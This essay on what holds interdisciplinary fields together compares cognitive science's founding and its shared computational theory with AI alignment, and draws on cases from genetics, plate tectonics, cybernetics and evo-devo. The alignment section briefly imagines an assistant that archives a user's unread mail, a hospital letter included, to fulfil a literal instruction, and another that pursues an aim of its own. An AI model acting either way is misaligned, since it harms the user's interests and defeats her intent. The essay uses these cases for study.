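# Shared theory and shared problem as what holds an interdisciplinary field together: cognitive science and AI alignment

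## Two fields and the question of what holds a field together

Cognitive science is the study of mind and intelligence by people from six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. It took shape between the 1950s and the 1970s, mostly in the United States, around the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996) counts more than a hundred universities with programmes in it. Its members have argued for decades about whether it is one field. The psychologist George Miller prefers the plural "cognitive sciences" in *The cognitive revolution* (2003), his memoir of helping to found the field.

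### How cognitive science began

Miller dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Experimental psychology in the United States was still largely behaviourist, studying only observable behaviour and treating talk of the mind as unscientific. The speakers that day did not accept this limit. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic. Nathaniel Rochester and his collaborators at IBM had used a computer to test the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how brain cells form working groups. Noam Chomsky set out a grammar with the precision of mathematics, and Miller spoke about the narrow limits of short-term memory. He left with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer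 simulation of thought were parts of a larger whole.

The institutions came about twenty years later. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, trace the first printed uses of the name "cognitive science" to two books of 1975. The journal *Cognitive Science* followed in 1977, according to the date on its first volume, though the Cognitive Science Society's *About* page gives 1976. Funding then came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American private funder that had just finished a successful neuroscience programme and wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. Miller heard that the foundation might fund only artificial intelligence. He said he argued "shamelessly" that the money would then be spent on computers, and that at least six disciplines had a stake. He regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and the other three as peripheral.

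The foundation accepted the argument, and in 1978 a committee wrote it a report on the state of the field. The report's one figure is a hexagon with a discipline at each corner and a line between any two that already had a joint area of research, such as psycholinguistics for psychology and linguistics, or computational linguistics for computer science and linguistics. The committee drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines. In August 1979 researchers met at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), in La Jolla, for what became the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The organisers incorporated the society that year.

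The field was narrower in practice than the hexagon implied. Abrahamsen and Bechtel found that computer scientists wrote eight of the articles in the journal's first volume, psychologists wrote six, and the two groups wrote one together. Most of the articles were about computational models.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers, users or society intend, though people in the field dispute the exact definition. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to get her inbox down to zero by Monday, and the assistant might archive four thousand messages unread, including a letter from the hospital. The assistant has done what she told it to do, but she wanted the important messages dealt with and the rest cleared away. She didn't say so because any human helper would have known it. The damage here is slight and easy to undo, but alignment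 researchers worry about the same gap between instruction and intention in systems that act for longer without supervision and control more than a mailbox. Most of these researchers come from machine learning, but philosophers, decision theorists, economists and some cognitive scientists also work on the question, so alignment, like cognitive science, has several parent disciplines.

### Cohesion, fragmentation and disagreement

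A field can "hold together" in many senses. In this report, *cohesion* is the degree to which researchers in a field use, criticise and build on one another's work across disciplines. It concerns what they do with each other's results, and only indirectly what they believe. *Fragmentation* is a lasting loss of cohesion, in which groups within the field stop using one another's results. A field can therefore fragment only if it once had some cohesion.

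It also follows that disagreement alone is not fragmentation, as the long debate over mental images shows. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to rotate geometric figures in their heads and found that response times increased linearly with the angle of rotation. They took this as a sign that the mind performs something like a continuous rotation. Alan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn likewise held that some mental representations are visual images, which a person can scan much as the eye scans a picture. Their opponents held that all mental representations consist of discrete symbols, closer to sentences than to pictures. Zenon Pylyshyn, the best known of them, accepted the timings from scanning experiments but disputed the explanation. He argued that people who imagine looking across a map know roughly how long real looking takes and reproduce that time. Neither side could make its case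 without the other's experiments. Neuroscientists later added their own evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports shows a close physical link between imagery and perception. On the definition above, a dispute in which psychologists, modellers and brain researchers have to keep answering each other counts as considerable cohesion. If the symbol camp had stopped reading imagery experiments, the field would have moved towards fragmentation, even without any open quarrel.

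Work is *multidisciplinary* when several disciplines study a subject side by side, and *interdisciplinary* when they combine their concepts, methods or results. The Sloan committee did both kinds of work. It met once, in Kansas City, where, as Miller recalls, everyone knew his own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours the experts in one discipline no longer wanted to judge another, so each summarized his own field, and Miller and two fellow editors patched the summaries together. This was almost purely multidisciplinary work. The lines of the hexagon represent interdisciplinary work, and the IBM study of 1956 is an example of it, since computer scientists ran a psychologist's theory about neurons on a machine. A multidisciplinary field can be large, busy and well funded and still have very little cohesion.

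### The shared-theory argument

A popular account of cognitive science explains both its rise and its troubles by a single theory. The *computational theory of mind* is the view that thinking consists of computations over mental representations, where a representation is an inner state that stands for something and guides thought or behaviour by doing so. The *shared-theory argument* has three premises:

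1. Cognitive science cohered because its members shared the computational theory of mind.
2. Later approaches to the mind ended that agreement.
3. The loss of agreement caused the field to fragment.

Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, comes closest to stating the whole argument. He writes that in the 1950s the digital computer supplied the only plausible notion of information processing, which allowed cognitive science to emerge as a highly unified discipline. Half a century of research then produced rival notions. He names three schools: the classical one, the connectionist one, which models thought with networks of simple neuron-like units, and the embodied one, which looks to the body and its surroundings. As a result, he says, cognitive science may be fragmenting. Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, argue more bluntly that various schools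 challenged the field's basic tenets from within and that it never became an integrated science.

The argument is attractive, and each premise could be false while the others are true. They also call for different kinds of evidence.

The claim that cognitive science cohered because of a shared theory is really two claims: that people held the theory, and that they worked together because they held it. Statements of belief can only establish the first. Evidence for the second would be cases where researchers used the theory to carry results from one discipline into another, as happened with Chomsky's grammar. In the version of the time, rules called transformations turned an underlying sentence structure into the form that people speak. Miller reported in 1962 that sentences with more transformations were harder to process and remember, an experiment that makes sense only if one suspects that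 a linguist's rules describe operations in the speaker's head. Later studies gave mixed results, as Abrahamsen and Bechtel note, but for the question of cohesion, it matters more that a linguistic theory shaped psychological experiments than whether the experiments confirmed it.

Evidence against this would be signs that something else held the field together, and the founding story offers several candidates. Miller's explanation is that each discipline had got far enough to see that some of its problems depended on problems that traditionally belonged to another. UCSD's *Department History* likewise describes the disciplines discovering an interest in "a common set of questions". Manera and Tirassa (2010) point to computer simulation, which some disciplines began in the mid-1950s to regard as the unifying method for studying the mind. Universities also received Sloan money on condition that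 they spent it on communication between disciplines, and seminars and symposia flourished for several years as a result. If people would have cooperated for reasons like these even without a shared theory, then the field had such a theory but was not held together by it.

Whether later approaches ended the agreement depends heavily on what the agreement was. In its weak form, the *broad computational thesis*, cognition is information processing over representations of some kind. In its strong form, the *classical computational thesis*, cognition is the rule-governed manipulation of structured symbols. A connectionist who gives up symbols but keeps representations rejects only the strong form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly counts connectionism as falling within the field's central hypothesis. Many advocates of dynamical systems theory, who describe the mind by equations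 for how a few variables change together over time, deny representations outright and so reject both forms. We therefore need evidence of what each new school rejected and how many researchers followed it. The shared-theory argument must also keep to one version of the thesis throughout, because connectionists' rejection of the strong form doesn't show that agreement on the weak form ended.

The causal claim, that lost agreement broke the field up, is the hardest of the three to establish. Records of who cites whom, who publishes together and who trains whom can show whether cohesion fell. If theoretical disputes caused a fall, it should come after them and follow the same lines, with connectionist and classical researchers ceasing to use each other's work. If psychologists of every school mostly cite psychologists, divisions between departments are a more likely cause than divisions between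 theories. Growth alone is another possible cause, and Dawson himself gives a precedent. Experimental psychology, he says, began as a unified science and fragmented as its topics and methods multiplied. That fragmentation did not require anyone to refute a shared theory. Funding may also have mattered, since the Sloan Foundation did not follow up its programme.

The timing is a further difficulty. In June 1979 a small conference at UCSD brought together the people who would revive neural networks, and Abrahamsen and Bechtel treat it as the turning point for connectionism. The Cognitive Science Society held its first meeting on the same campus two months later. If a settled theory ever united the organised field, it did so very briefly or before the field had a society. In 1978, before connectionism had challenged anyone, the experts on the Kansas City committee each knew only two or three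 findings from one another's subjects. They do not look like the leaders of a cohesive science. This is one anecdote, told twenty-five years later, but if it was typical, the later separation of the disciplines was partly a failure to come together in the first place, which a quarrel of the 1980s cannot explain.

### The contrast with alignment

People usually describe AI alignment as the opposite case, a field with a shared problem but no shared theory. They often call it *pre-paradigmatic*, a term that goes back to the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn and means that a field's members share no standard theories, methods or examples of good work. If that description is right, alignment can help test whether a field needs a shared theory to hold together. If alignment researchers still use and criticise one another's work across disciplines, then a field can cohere without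 a shared theory, and the fact that cognitive science thrived while it had one would not be enough to show that the theory united it. If they work in separate camps, the shared-theory argument would gain some support.

Neither half of the description has been established yet. In the example of the emptied inbox, one researcher may see an assistant that misunderstood its user's wishes, while another may worry more about an assistant that understood them but had some other aim. These could be two parts of one problem, or two problems with the same name. Alignment researchers may also share many assumptions that they seldom write down, even though they have no official theory.

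Cognitive science does not fit the contrast neatly either. The Cognitive Science Society describes its members as people with a common goal, "understanding the nature of the human mind", and does not ask them to hold any theory about it. Dawson explores the hypothesis that the field's idea of a cognitive architecture, roughly the basic structures and operations on which a mind runs, is still pre-paradigmatic after half a century of research.

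## How a shared theory can hold a field together

"Shared theory" can mean at least four things, and a group of researchers can have any one of them without the others:

- A *specific theory* makes claims definite enough to fail a test. The claim that genes are parts of chromosomes is an example.
- A *framework assumption* is a broad claim about what the subject matter consists of. Followers of Descartes assumed that the universe is a huge clockwork in which a push is the only cause of motion. No single experiment could refute this, but anyone who believed it had to reject forces that act at a distance and look for a hidden mechanism instead.
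- A *formal vocabulary* is a set of terms, equations or notations in which people can state their claims, including claims that contradict each other.
- A *model of good work* is a solved problem that people imitate when they meet a new one.

People can share a vocabulary without agreeing on how to apply it. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives the example of Newton's second law, f = ma. An outsider who heard physicists use it without objection still wouldn't know whether they agreed on how to apply it, because the equation changes with the problem. For free fall it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope it takes a form in which the original is hard to recognise. Students learn to find the right version by working through problems. Physicists can use the law together because they also share examples of good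 work.

A field can also hold together without a shared framework assumption. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists used combining weights and the laws of constant and multiple proportions, which John Dalton's atomic theory had brought into general use. Yet they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Kuhn concludes that how much agreement a community needs depends on what its members do.

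### Philosophers on what unites researchers

Kuhn first used the word "paradigm" for almost everything that a scientific community shares, and a sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses of it. In a 1969 postscript, he renamed this set of shared things the *disciplinary matrix* and described four main components: formal laws such as f = ma, models of what the world is like, values such as accurate prediction, and *exemplars*, the solved problems from which students learn. People can share values but apply them differently. For example, Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected it to be resolved.

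Kuhn (1962) argues that researchers learn theory, methods and standards together, so when a paradigm is replaced, their idea of a legitimate problem often changes too. Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier thought they had to explain why some substances are acidic and others metallic or combustible. Lavoisier's reform removed the "principles" they had used to do so, and for much of the nineteenth century no one faulted a chemical theory for leaving such qualities unexplained. Two schools that disagree about which problems a theory must solve will, in Kuhn's words, "talk through each other". But Kuhn also thought that competition between schools in the sciences usually ends quickly, with one paradigm replacing another. He was not describing a mature field that splits into several schools and stays split, so his account is not enough to support the third premise of the shared-theory argument.

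Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), examines why scientists keep a theory despite contrary evidence. He divides a research programme into a *hard core*, which its members decide not to question, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust instead. In his imaginary example, the core is Newton's mechanics with the law of gravitation, and a planet strays from its predicted path. The Newtonian keeps the core throughout. He first attributes the deviation to an unseen smaller planet. When no telescope finds one, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and when a satellite detects no cloud, he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

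To keep this from becoming a way to never admit a mistake, Lakatos judges the whole series of theories. A series is *progressive* if each new version predicts more than the last and some of the new predictions come true, and *degenerating* if the changes only explain the trouble away. He says every theory faces known counterexamples from the start, so researchers should drop one only when they have a better one. Changing the belt is therefore ordinary research, while giving up the core means leaving the programme for a rival. The core can be a specific theory, like Newton's, or a framework assumption, like Descartes's view of the universe as clockwork. Whether cognitive science fails Lakatos's test is a separate question, partly because he was assessing series of theories and not groups of people, and a programme could progress in one department while the other five ignored it.

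Larry Laudan proposed a looser unit in 1977, the *research tradition*. Its members share general assumptions about what their domain contains and how to study it, but their specific theories may conflict. Unlike Lakatos, Laudan allowed the central assumptions to change, so a tradition can outlive any one of them if the change is gradual. Researchers have reason to leave a tradition when a rival solves problems better. Laudan might count a move from symbols to neural networks as a development within one tradition, where Lakatos might see the end of a programme.

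These accounts fit a single discipline best. In *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science*, Andersen (2016) points out that the classical philosophers of scientific change pictured a specialty as a group of very similar experts with much the same training, and largely ignored research that cuts across disciplines. Cognitive science never had such a group, because its members were trained in six different disciplines.

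*Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) deals directly with relations between fields. It defines a field by a central problem, a set of facts that bear on it, expectations about what a solution will look like, techniques, and sometimes a theory. An *interfield theory* explains how what one field studies relates to what another studies. Researchers in one field may locate something that the other only postulates, find out what it is made of, describe the structure behind a known function, or supply the cause of a known effect. Neither field absorbs the other. Darden and Maull say they have not explored how fields decline, and they don't discuss what happens when researchers give up an interfield theory. On their account, though, each field would then keep its own problem and techniques but lose a reason to consult the other. This is close to fragmentation in the sense used here, and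 it could happen without the work in either field getting worse.

### How the connection works

Darden and Maull's main example comes from the study of heredity. By 1903 cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, had good reason to think that chromosomes carry the hereditary material, but they could not tell how a chromosome produces any particular trait. Geneticists bred organisms and recorded the traits of the offspring. Some inferred that there must be units of inheritance, but breeding could not show where those units were. In 1903 and 1904 Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri, working independently, noticed that the units and the chromosomes behaved alike in several respects, and proposed that the units, now called genes, are in or on the chromosomes.

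Anyone who accepted that genes are in chromosomes had to reconcile the findings of cytology with those of breeding experiments. Cytologists had believed that the chromosomes an animal inherits from each parent stay together as a set, and that the two sets separate whole when the animal forms eggs or sperm. But breeding experiments showed that traits from the two parents recombine independently. If the theory was right, chromosomes had to do the same, and when cytologists looked again they found that chromosomes do recombine. The theory also predicted that some genes would tend to pass to the offspring together, because an organism has far fewer chromosomes than genes and so some genes must share a chromosome. Geneticists then found such genes. In each case, researchers in one discipline had to change their model because of a result they could not have obtained with their own techniques.

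A shared theory also affects which results people think are worth pursuing. Cytologists had long seen places where chromosomes intertwine, called chiasmata, but paid them little attention because they knew of no function they served. Then geneticists discovered that genes usually inherited together are sometimes inherited separately. T. H. Morgan connected this with the chiasmata. Later work showed that chromosomes do exchange parts there, and chiasmata became a centre of research.

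Sometimes the gaps in a theory bring in a third discipline. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed the operon theory, which explains how a bacterium switches the genes for digesting lactose on and off. Their genetic evidence pointed to a substance, the repressor, that blocks these genes, but could not show what it was made of. Biochemists isolated it in 1966, using a chemical affinity that the operon theory had predicted. Earlier failures to isolate it had led Monod and his colleagues to ask how a protein's shape controls its activity, a question for physical chemists, and to propose a second interfield theory in 1965.

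Finally, a shared theory can provide a curriculum. Andersen describes how novices work through series of solved problems until they can recognise a new problem as one of a known type. People who share this training can also check one another's results, and cohesion depends partly on this kind of criticism. Checking is harder when a project combines several disciplines, because no single group of peers can judge all of it. A theory that spans two fields gives some people a reason to learn both sets of techniques. Calvin Bridges, who worked with Morgan, was one of the most successful at combining breeding with microscopy.

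A field doesn't need one grand theory to hold together. Andersen argues that collaborators need their concepts, models or generalisations to interlock at selected points, and must know just enough of each other's basics to recognise those points. They defer to one another on the rest. Physicists and chemists who study nanocrystals together can work this way. Many small connections might therefore hold a field together, even though outsiders credit the one large idea that everybody mentions.

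### Plate tectonics and cybernetics

Plate tectonics is the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move relative to one another. Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents drift, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. Most geophysicists rejected the idea, largely because he could not identify a credible force that would move the continents. For half a century, the idea did little to bring the earth sciences together.

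This changed in the 1960s, when the idea led to predictions that several disciplines could check. Harry Hess had proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. Ship surveys had found stripes of alternating magnetism on the sea floor, and lavas on land showed that the Earth's magnetic field had reversed many times. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews connected the three. If Hess was right, each stripe preserves the direction of the field when its rock cooled, and the stripes should match on either side of the ridge. Dividing a stripe's width by the time between reversals, as dated from lavas on land, then gives the speed of spreading. For instance, a stripe 20 kilometres wide that took a million years to form implies a speed of 2 centimetres a year on that side of the ridge.

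Two years later Tuzo Wilson predicted that, if the sea floor was spreading, the rock along the faults that join offset sections of a ridge would slip in the opposite direction to the one the offset suggests. Lynn Sykes examined earthquake records and reported in 1967 that the rock slipped as Wilson had predicted. By then a claim about how a plate moves had to satisfy people who dated lavas, people who measured magnetism at sea and people who read seismograms.

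Cybernetics began with at least as much promise. Norbert Wiener, who named the field, defined it by the role of feedback in controlling natural and artificial systems and steering them towards goals. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and uses the difference from the desired temperature to turn the heating on or off. Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe an interdisciplinary conference on the subject, co-organised by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, that thrived from 1945 to 1953. Cybernetics did not last as a unified movement, but it left "splinters of influence" in many fields, including work on artificial neural networks and a model of purposive human action that George Miller published with two colleagues in 1960.

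The most likely explanation is that earth scientists studied the same object, while cyberneticists applied the same description to different objects. A seismologist and a specialist in magnetism were measuring the motion of the same plate, so their results could contradict each other. An engineer's thermostat and a physiologist's reflex both involve feedback, but a discovery about the reflex implies nothing about the thermostat. Each group in cybernetics could therefore keep the shared vocabulary and ignore the other groups' research without harming its own.

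Cybernetics did have some mathematics behind its vocabulary. Wiener recalled in his 1948 book that he and the engineer Julian Bigelow had reasoned that a system with excessive feedback would overshoot and begin to oscillate. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients did this when reaching for a pencil, and he immediately named purpose tremor, a condition associated with damage to the cerebellum. Engineering had given them a real clue about neurology, but engineers would have had no reason to revise their theory of feedback if no such patients had existed.

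The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to theory. Earth scientists often shared departments, and navies had strong reasons to pay for surveys of the sea floor. Cyberneticists went back to separate disciplines after each conference, and Wiener broke with McCulloch in the early 1950s. Two cases cannot show how much each difference mattered, but the contrast fits the history of genetics, where the decisive step was to claim that two fields were looking at the same thing. "Thinking is computation" could be a claim of this kind, that a particular grammar or program runs in people's heads, which linguists, programmers and psychologists could each help to refute. It could also be a convenient way of talking about very different systems, like "feedback", and would then have much less power to hold a field together.

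### Whether the theory comes first

In *Interdisciplinarity in Cognitive Science and the Nature of Cognition* (2023), Gärtner and Clowes make the strongest claim for the influence of theory on cognitive science. Loet Leydesdorff and Robert Goldstone had concluded in a 2013 study that cognitive psychology is absorbing the field, which Gärtner and Clowes call premature. They argue that interdisciplinary relations follow from the current theoretical framework, so these relations fluctuate with the prevailing idea of what cognition is. They think the return towards cognitive psychology, and the accompanying move towards biology and neuroscience, is a product of earlier interdisciplinary research, and they expect new frameworks to make new connections possible.

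If thinking is symbol manipulation that could run on any suitable hardware, a psychologist has much to learn from a logician or a programmer and can study the brain later. If thinking depends on how neurons are connected, or on the body, the psychologist has more use for a neuroscientist or a roboticist. The thesis therefore plausibly explains which disciplines work together. It is less convincing about how much they work together, since researchers can change partners without changing the total amount of collaboration. The general thesis is also hard to test, because some framework is always in place and usually changing, so a supporter could attribute almost any change in collaboration to it. A fair test would date the change of framework from what researchers wrote, state in advance which disciplines should work together more, and only then look at citations and joint papers.

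Their point about earlier research complicates any such count. A psychologist who has learned to write simulations may no longer need a computer scientist as a co-author, so exchange between the two disciplines can fall because earlier exchange succeeded. If the decline lasts, the field still becomes less cohesive, but not because researchers stopped agreeing.

A more basic objection is that cohesion may produce the shared theory, rather than result from it. People who already share a department, a funder and an annual conference will tend to pick up the same theory, and those who reject it may leave or never get hired. A loss of agreement might then be a symptom of groups drifting apart for other reasons. Kuhn admitted to a version of this difficulty, because he had defined a paradigm as what the members of a community share, and a community as the people who share a paradigm. He proposed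 identifying the community first, by looking at who attends which conferences, who exchanges drafts and who cites whom, and only then asking what its members have in common. Andersen reports that sociologists who did this found many relations that criss-cross between specialties, rather than the clear boundaries Kuhn expected.

The historical cases partly support both the view that a shared theory comes before cooperation and the view that cooperation comes first. Sutton and Boveri published before anyone had an established programme that combined breeding with microscopy, and Morgan's group built one over the following two decades, so the theory came before most of the cooperation. But Darden and Maull list conditions that make an interfield theory likely: existing knowledge that connects the fields, a shared interest in different aspects of one phenomenon, and questions that one field cannot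 answer alone. Some contact and a common problem therefore came before the theory. The same is true of plate tectonics, where Vine was Matthews's student at Cambridge and the surveys were already under way. A little cohesion probably makes a unifying theory possible, and the theory then produces much more cohesion.

The objection is a good reason not to infer much from agreement within a close-knit group, but it explains less well why geneticists took an interest in chiasmata, the points where chromosomes intertwine. They had a reason to care where these points were because of the claim that genes are in chromosomes, and friendship with cytologists or money from the same foundation would not have given them that reason. In cognitive science, Miller's experiments on Chomsky's transformations are evidence of the same kind.

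## How a shared problem can hold a field together

Geneticists and cytologists both wanted to know how parents pass on their traits before anyone had a theory that connected the two fields. A shared problem might therefore explain some of the cooperation that people credit to a shared theory, and it might be enough by itself to hold some fields together.

A shared problem can hold a field together only if "problem" has a narrower meaning than its everyday one. People have a *shared topic* if they study the same thing. A shipping economist, a marine biologist and a specialist in maritime law all study the sea, but none is likely to have to correct a paper because of what the others found. People have a *shared goal* if they want the same outcome. A charity that hands out mosquito nets and a laboratory that develops a malaria vaccine both want fewer deaths from malaria, but each could work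 for years without reading the other's reports. People have a *shared problem* if they would accept roughly the same things as a solution, and if one person's answer to part of it can count for or against another's. The charity and the laboratory would have a shared problem if they had to work out why malaria deaths in one district fell by half, because deaths prevented by the nets cannot also be attributed to the vaccine.

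A shared topic can be hard to tell from a shared problem. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2010) notes that different questions drive the disciplines of cognitive science, with psychologists likely to ask how people process something and linguists likely to ask how it is structured. The two disciplines share a problem, rather than only a topic, when an answer to one question can count for or against an answer to the other.

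### Problem agendas

The philosopher of biology Alan Love argues in *Evolution and Development* (2024) that the large problems of biology are structured lists of questions, which he calls *problem agendas*. A geneticist might answer "Which genes affect how this type of cell forms?" in one paper, but "How do cells come to differ from one another?" covers dozens of questions, which biologists have added to and revised over generations.

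Some questions on the list are about a pattern, such as when jaws first appeared in the history of vertebrates, and others are about the process that produced it. Some require data (how much does this trait vary?) and others require theory (how should a model represent a gene that affects several traits at once?). Few people have the training to answer all of them, so different disciplines work on different ones.

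The questions also depend on one another. Researchers can't say which change in the embryo produced the jaw until someone has worked out which ancestors lacked one. This dependence matters more for holding the field together than the variety of questions does, because anyone working on the later question has to use the answer to the earlier one. Without such links, the questions about jaws would have only a topic in common.

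Each agenda also has *criteria of adequacy*, the standards an answer must meet to count as a solution. People can agree on these before they have an answer. For example, a detective can require any account of a burglary to explain both the open window and the silent dog before naming a suspect. The detective can also use this criterion to decide whom to consult, such as someone who knows about dogs.

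### The origin of evolutionary novelties

Love's main example is the origin of *evolutionary novelties*, body parts or functions that a group of organisms has and its ancestors lacked. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt, in *Beyond Reduction and Pluralism*, gives the vertebrate jaw, bird feathers and the turtle shell as examples. The turtle is particularly hard to explain because its shoulder blades are inside its rib cage, while its ancestors had theirs outside. It is unclear how an adult skeleton could have changed gradually from one arrangement to the other. Novelties are one of the central problems of evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how changes in the growth of embryos contribute to evolution.

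Love gives three criteria of adequacy for this agenda. An explanation must cover both the form of the new part and its function. It must be general enough to apply beyond one case and abstract enough to bring together findings from different methods. It also needs "intricacy and balance": roughly, it should answer every kind of question on the list, not only those that suit one discipline.

The evolution of fins into limbs shows which disciplines these criteria call for. Specialists in phylogeny, who reconstruct evolutionary family trees, identify the branch on which limbs appeared. Palaeontologists supply fossils of the intermediate forms. Morphologists have compared skeletons and found that the fin rays disappeared and the bones that form first as cartilage expanded. Developmental biologists have to explain how embryos came to grow limbs instead of fins, and they have found that fin rays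 and digits share some features as they develop. Functional morphologists study how bones, muscles and nerves work together, partly by watching living fish move. Ecologists and biogeographers ask how animals with half-formed limbs could have survived in their surroundings, or even benefited. The explanation must also be consistent with what population geneticists know about how genetic changes spread.

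Brigandt argues that developmental biology and functional morphology contribute most to explaining how new body parts evolve. Natural selection works on variants that already exist, so it cannot explain why embryos produced those variants. Love describes a study by Pere Alberch and Emily Gale (1985) that illustrates the point, though it concerns lost body parts rather than new ones. Over the course of evolution, some frogs lost toes from the big-toe side of the foot, and some salamanders lost them from the little-toe side. In both groups, the toes that disappeared are the ones that form last in the embryo. Selection for fewer toes might explain why toes disappeared, but not why frogs and salamanders lost different ones. Brigandt adds that this ranking of disciplines holds only for this problem, and that molecular biology may matter most for another.

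None of these contributions follows from the others, and Brigandt doubts that even a complete explanation of novelty would amount to a theory. He expects it to be a collection of concepts, data, methods and models that people link for this one purpose. Such a collection is looser than an interfield theory, such as the claim that genes are in chromosomes, which linked two fields permanently. A developmental biologist might work with a palaeontologist on limbs and with somebody else on the next problem. Brigandt recommends that scientists find as much unity as they need to solve the problem, whereas the philosopher Philip Kitcher had recommended that they find as much as they can.

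The history of evo-devo gives his view some support. In 1981 a workshop on evolution and development brought together palaeontologists, morphologists, embryologists, geneticists and mathematical biologists. Three years later, two groups reported that very different animals share a stretch of DNA, the homeobox, in genes that control development. The disciplines had therefore met to discuss the questions before the discovery that many biologists remember as the start of the field. They shared a good deal of theory, since they all accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but they lacked a shared explanation of how new structures arise.

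The case is better evidence that a problem can bring disciplines together than that those disciplines will solve it. When Brigandt was writing, around 2010, biologists could not satisfactorily explain any of his examples.

### Explanatory and practical problems

The origin of limbs is an *explanatory problem*, in which researchers want to know why something happened. In a *practical problem*, they want to know how to bring something about. An explanation succeeds if it meets the criteria of adequacy, while a practical solution succeeds if the outcome occurs. Either kind of success is possible without the other. The historian of science Peter Galison remarks in *Trading with the Enemy* that, with many proven drugs, patients who demanded a persuasive explanation of how the drug works before taking it would die in the waiting room. Astronomers can explain why a star explodes without being able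 to cause or prevent the explosion.

Sustainability science is largely about practical problems. Natural and social scientists in the field study how societies can prevent environmental change or cope with it. Thorén and Persson (2013), in *The Philosophy of Interdisciplinarity*, argue that these disciplines often have no common theory and may be too different to develop one. Some researchers don't want one. A senior scientist at a European centre told them that her group avoids the label "sustainability science" because turning the work into a discipline would close off contact with others.

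Thorén and Persson think that *problem-feeding* often connects such disciplines instead. Researchers in one discipline run into a problem they cannot solve alone and pass it to another. Sometimes the second discipline never returns a solution. For example, in 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues identified parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Indian monsoon, that could change abruptly once people push them past a threshold. Social scientists are better placed to study which policies would keep the world from crossing these thresholds and what might stop governments from adopting them. Climate scientists can continue much of their own research without the answers.

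In other cases the solution does come back, as it did with carbon dioxide and the oceans. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 5 to 6 °C. But seawater dissolves carbon dioxide, and if the oceans absorbed any surplus quickly, the concentration in the air would barely change. Researchers argued about this for decades, and by 1957 their estimates of how long a molecule stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years.

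That year the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess pointed to two mechanisms. First, chemical reactions in the surface water resist changes in acidity, so the water soon releases most of the gas it dissolves. By a 1959 estimate, a 10 per cent rise in the atmosphere's carbon dioxide is balanced by a rise of only about 1 per cent in the ocean's. Second, the ocean's layers mix very slowly, over thousands of years on current understanding, so the deep water cannot take up the rest quickly enough to matter. People who studied the climate could then no longer assume that the oceans would remove the surplus. Their problem began with Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the ice ages, but the same answer was essential to the practical problem of global warming.

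This two-way exchange produces more cohesion than one-way exchange because each side uses the other's results. An interfield theory is neither necessary for this exchange nor enough to guarantee it. People must also accept the solution they get back, either because it meets their own standards or because they trust those who produced it. Thorén and Persson report that distrust between natural and social scientists sometimes hinders collaboration even where theories connect their subjects.

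The exchange can also break down over language. Courts ask physicians whether an accident caused an injury, and one physician asked why they bother, since they kept ruling for the patient when the medical experts had answered no. Lawyers and scientists seem to mean different things by "cause", so the physicians were not quite answering the lawyers' question. *What makes interdisciplinarity difficult?* (2018) traces some failed collaborations between ecologists and economists to a similar source, working practices that suit only one domain. A shared problem sometimes gives researchers a reason to remove these barriers. When geneticists needed to know what mutations physically are, "mutation" came to mean an inheritable change in DNA sequence, and biochemists could then take up the question.

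How long this kind of cohesion lasts is less clear. Thorén and Persson say that problem-feeding can be local and temporary, but they also quote the economist Ronald Coase, who thought that in the long run a profession coheres mainly because of its subject matter and "the kind of question which the practitioners are trying to answer". Both could be right, since two disciplines may part after solving a single problem but can stay together for generations if each answer raises further questions.

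Thorén and Persson conclude that sustainability researchers should seek a unified theory only where it would help solve their problems, because people judge the research by its outcomes. This is sensible, but some outcomes take decades to appear, and nobody can try two climate policies on the same planet and compare them. In the meantime, people have to judge proposals with models, so a disagreement about theory can become a disagreement about which proposal is working. AI alignment, whose problem is at least partly practical, may face the same difficulty.

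### The objection that problems depend on theories

All of this assumes that people with different theories can have the same problem, which some philosophers would deny. In Kuhn's example, chemists stopped trying to explain why metals are metallic once they had adopted Lavoisier's theory. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further and held, according to Galison's *Trading Zone*, that theories shape observations at every level and that any part of the phenomena can be reinterpreted. If so, two groups with different theories would not even have the same facts to explain. A shared problem would then presuppose a shared theory, and the theory would be what held the field together.

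Evo-devo provides an example. In 1960 Ernst Mayr, a leading neo-Darwinist biologist, also wrote about the emergence of novelties. According to Brigandt, Mayr and his colleagues wanted to know how an existing structure could take on a new function while natural selection still favoured the old one. Evo-devo researchers want to know how a structure with no counterpart in the ancestors came to exist at all. The two groups used the word "novelty" for different problems because they held different theories. One neo-Darwinist even argued that the development of individuals has nothing to do with evolution.

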